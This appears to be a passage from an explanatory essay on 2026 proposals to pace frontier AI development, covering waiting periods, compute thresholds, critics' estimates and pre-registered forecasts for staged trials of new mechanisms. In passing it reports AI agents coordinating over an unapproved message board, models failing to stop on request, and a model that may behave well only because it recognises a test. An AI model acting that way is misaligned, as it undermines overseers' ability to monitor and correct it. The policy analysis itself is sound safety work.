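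Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticizes this approach on behalf of the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*. Under safety-case-based pacing, a company has to convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control, and has to halt if it cannot. Westover compares this to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is might find that the brakes work more slowly than expected. Westover also argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe, so auditors would have to make judgments without a principled basis while companies pressed them to approve.

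Some rules use the computing power used in training as a proxy for ability. In October 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress that counted models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations as frontier models. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Such a limit could also cover too little if the danger came from a mechanism that scaling experiments did not sample. A system that learned from its own notes after release might become much more capable without adding anything to its training total.

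The mechanism trigger follows most directly from the unsampled-mechanism objection. A company that wanted to give its models a lasting memory would first have to try it in a small system and measure its effect on alignment. But someone has to decide which changes count as new. If a laboratory changes its methods 30 times a year and each change requires a two-week trial, the trials add up to 60 weeks, so the laboratory would have to run some of them at the same time or limit the rule to major changes. The rule also depends on people noticing the change. OpenAI's agents used a message board that nobody had approved, so no one would have submitted it for a trial.

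Even a well-known mechanism can be hard to separate from ordinary work. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, AI writes code to filter training data, which companies have allowed for years. At the other, an AI builds its successor without any human intervention or understanding, and the successor does the same. A rule on recursive self-improvement has to draw a line somewhere between them.

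### What the proposals of 2026 would do

In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). The signers were asking for the ability to slow down if it became necessary. OpenAI endorsed the statement, saying that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

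Preparing this way makes sense if a warning may never come, because governments can build the tools before they know whether they need them. But it leaves open what would make anyone use them. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained in November that nobody knew what pacing meant in practice. For Leicht, pacing means continually choosing how fast development goes, whereas in a pause developers halt and later resume.

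Amodei's first essay on the subject, in September, argued that companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention has time to keep up. His November essay outlines a law with five elements:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test the models, and the government could block both releases and internal training.
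- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- A model with significantly greater capabilities could not help improve future frontier models during a waiting period, set at perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. An agency could increase it substantially.
- The government would hold back models that reached capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

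Of these elements, the waiting period depends least on a warning, because it applies however well the model behaves. It also limits one possible unsampled mechanism, an AI that builds its own successors. But developers could argue about what counts as "significantly greater", or improve their models in small steps that never meet the definition.

Anthropic also delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to at least January. Constantin reports that no safety or security incident caused the delay. Amodei wants to use the time to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment, and will extend the delay if he is not satisfied. He opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

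A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own. They called for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Companies would raise these limits only as safeguards proved effective. In *AI*, a newsletter commentary on both essays, Parekh (2026) points out that OpenAI's version has no waiting period, government role or enforcement.

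### Too weak, or too convenient?

The AI Futures Project estimated how much time these measures would gain. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up throughout, would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. The six-week delay to pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research would continue, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. These figures are medians of very wide ranges.

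Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one. He doubts that anyone is only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, so he thinks making the risk very low would take many years of slowing down. The United States doesn't have a lead that long over China, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international agreement.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, is harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei offering to slow to 50. After reading the November essay, he changed the 50 to 85. If six more generations of models remain before people lose control, and all progress stops during each wait, a 14-day wait per generation would gain 84 days. The actual gain would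 be smaller, because Anthropic can continue its research with older models during each wait. Häggström also objects that Amodei wants a 60-to-90-day rule but will not adopt it unless competitors do.

These critics share a premise that driving in fog illustrates. If nobody can see the edge, slowing down helps only if the driver uses the extra time to find out where it is. Likewise, a pause helps only if people use the time to find out where the danger lies, as the earlier calculation about a halt with no natural end showed.

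Other critics think the proposals serve the companies that make them. Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets regulators to act in its interest (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). In September he had told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down (Saunders, *AIPolitics 29*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium at about the same time and said companies were responsible for making AI safe.

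People who want much stricter rules also warn of regulatory capture. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself while Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Westover fears that companies would continue to act dangerously with official approval. Sacks and Westover both warn of capture, but Sacks expects the rules to burden smaller firms, while Westover expects them to fail to restrain large ones.

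The charge that these precautions favor large companies is least persuasive for the waiting period. The rule would apply first to whichever company had the strongest model, and competitors could catch up while it waited. Mandatory testing and licensed auditors are more likely to favor large companies, which can afford them more easily. That would be a reason to design the tests carefully, but it doesn't affect how likely a sharp left turn is.

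If the worry is false, the harm done by a slowdown depends partly on whether people could speed up again. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that investment drives most of the current progress and depends on momentum, so a pause would probably end in a long slump that might prevent superintelligence from ever being developed. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, KatjaGrace (2026) thinks an extremely long delay in restarting is unlikely, because people will not forget about something so valuable. The 14-day wait is too short to test either view. A slowdown of several years might be long enough, but by then the harm from a wrong prediction would already have happened.

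Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a precaution that doesn't wait for a trigger. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, they suggest that companies disclose how they use their computing power, that auditors verify this, and that companies move much of it from capabilities research to safety research and serving customers. They estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a rapid feedback loop of AI improving AI, by about a year. They think this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. A cap would apply even if models passed every alignment test, but it would do less against a mechanism that needed little computing power. According to Parekh, Amodei prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer.

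### Writing the predictions down first

Extra time is more useful against this kind of danger if people spend it making the danger testable. Developers could introduce each new mechanism in stages, and before each stage, proponents and critics could write down what they expect alignment tests to find.

Suppose a company wants to add lasting memory to a model that fails to stop in 2% of tasks. The memory has room for 100 notes at first, then 1,000, then 10,000. Before each stage, both sides give a probability for each range of failure rates, and an independent evaluator keeps the forecasts, runs the test and publishes the result. The table shows invented forecasts for one stage. It also shows how the result should affect someone who starts out 30% confident in the worry and trusts each side to know what its own view implies.

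| Failure rate with memory | Proponents' forecast | Critics' forecast | New confidence in the worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3% | 50% | 85% | 20% |
| 3% to 8% | 25% | 12% | 47% |
| Above 8% | 25% | 3% | 78% |

If the company later tested two other mechanisms with the same forecasts, and all three results were below 3%, the confidence would fall to about 8%. This calculation assumes the three results are independent, which is more plausible for different mechanisms than for three sizes of the same memory.

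The forecasts are useful even before anybody runs the test. If both sides forecast the same result, the test can't distinguish their views, and a regulator would know not to let the company go further just because of a good score.

A surprising result could itself be a reason to stop. If both sides gave a result less than a 5% chance and it happened anyway, neither understood the mechanism, and the company should stop before the next stage. This works only if the early stages are small enough that a surprise does little harm. The designers of the 1954 hydrogen bomb learned only from the explosion itself that their forecast was far off.

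Some real examples come close to this procedure, but none completes it. Barnett and Kokotajlo discussed bets on whether more agentic models would still accept correction, but they didn't agree on a test or a number. Liu and colleagues made numerical predictions about the side effects of alignment training before they ran it, but the training was of a familiar kind and there was no opposing forecast. Lifland's estimates are numerical and came before the proposed law, but they concern how fast AI will progress, not whether it will stay aligned. The exchange between Barnett and Kokotajlo would have been the easiest to turn into a test, since they already disagreed about models near human level. They still needed to agree on a shutdown test and a date, and each needed to predict a failure rate.

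### What small trials cannot reveal

A staged trial can miss a danger that depends on scale. Krakovna and colleagues described an AI whose stored knowledge passes a critical point. If that point lies at 50,000 notes, the trials with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 notes would all look fine, and the company would discover the problem only after release. Smaller steps would help, but nobody knows in advance how small they need to be. Similarly, a trial with ten agents might never produce the kind of coordination that occurred among hundreds in July.

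The trials also can't give an AI a real opportunity to take power, so they leave open the problem of the co-worker who plays dictator for a day. They can't rule out that the model recognizes the trial, either. OpenAI's o3 increasingly wrote about being tested as its training progressed, and a model that behaves well because it knows it is being tested would produce good results at every stage.

Developers could reduce these gaps by limiting what a system can do after the trials as well as during them. For example, a company could keep the memory at 10,000 notes until it had tested 20,000, let supervisors read and delete the notes, and deny the system access to its own training. These limits would still help if the forecasts were wrong, as long as the system could not get around them.
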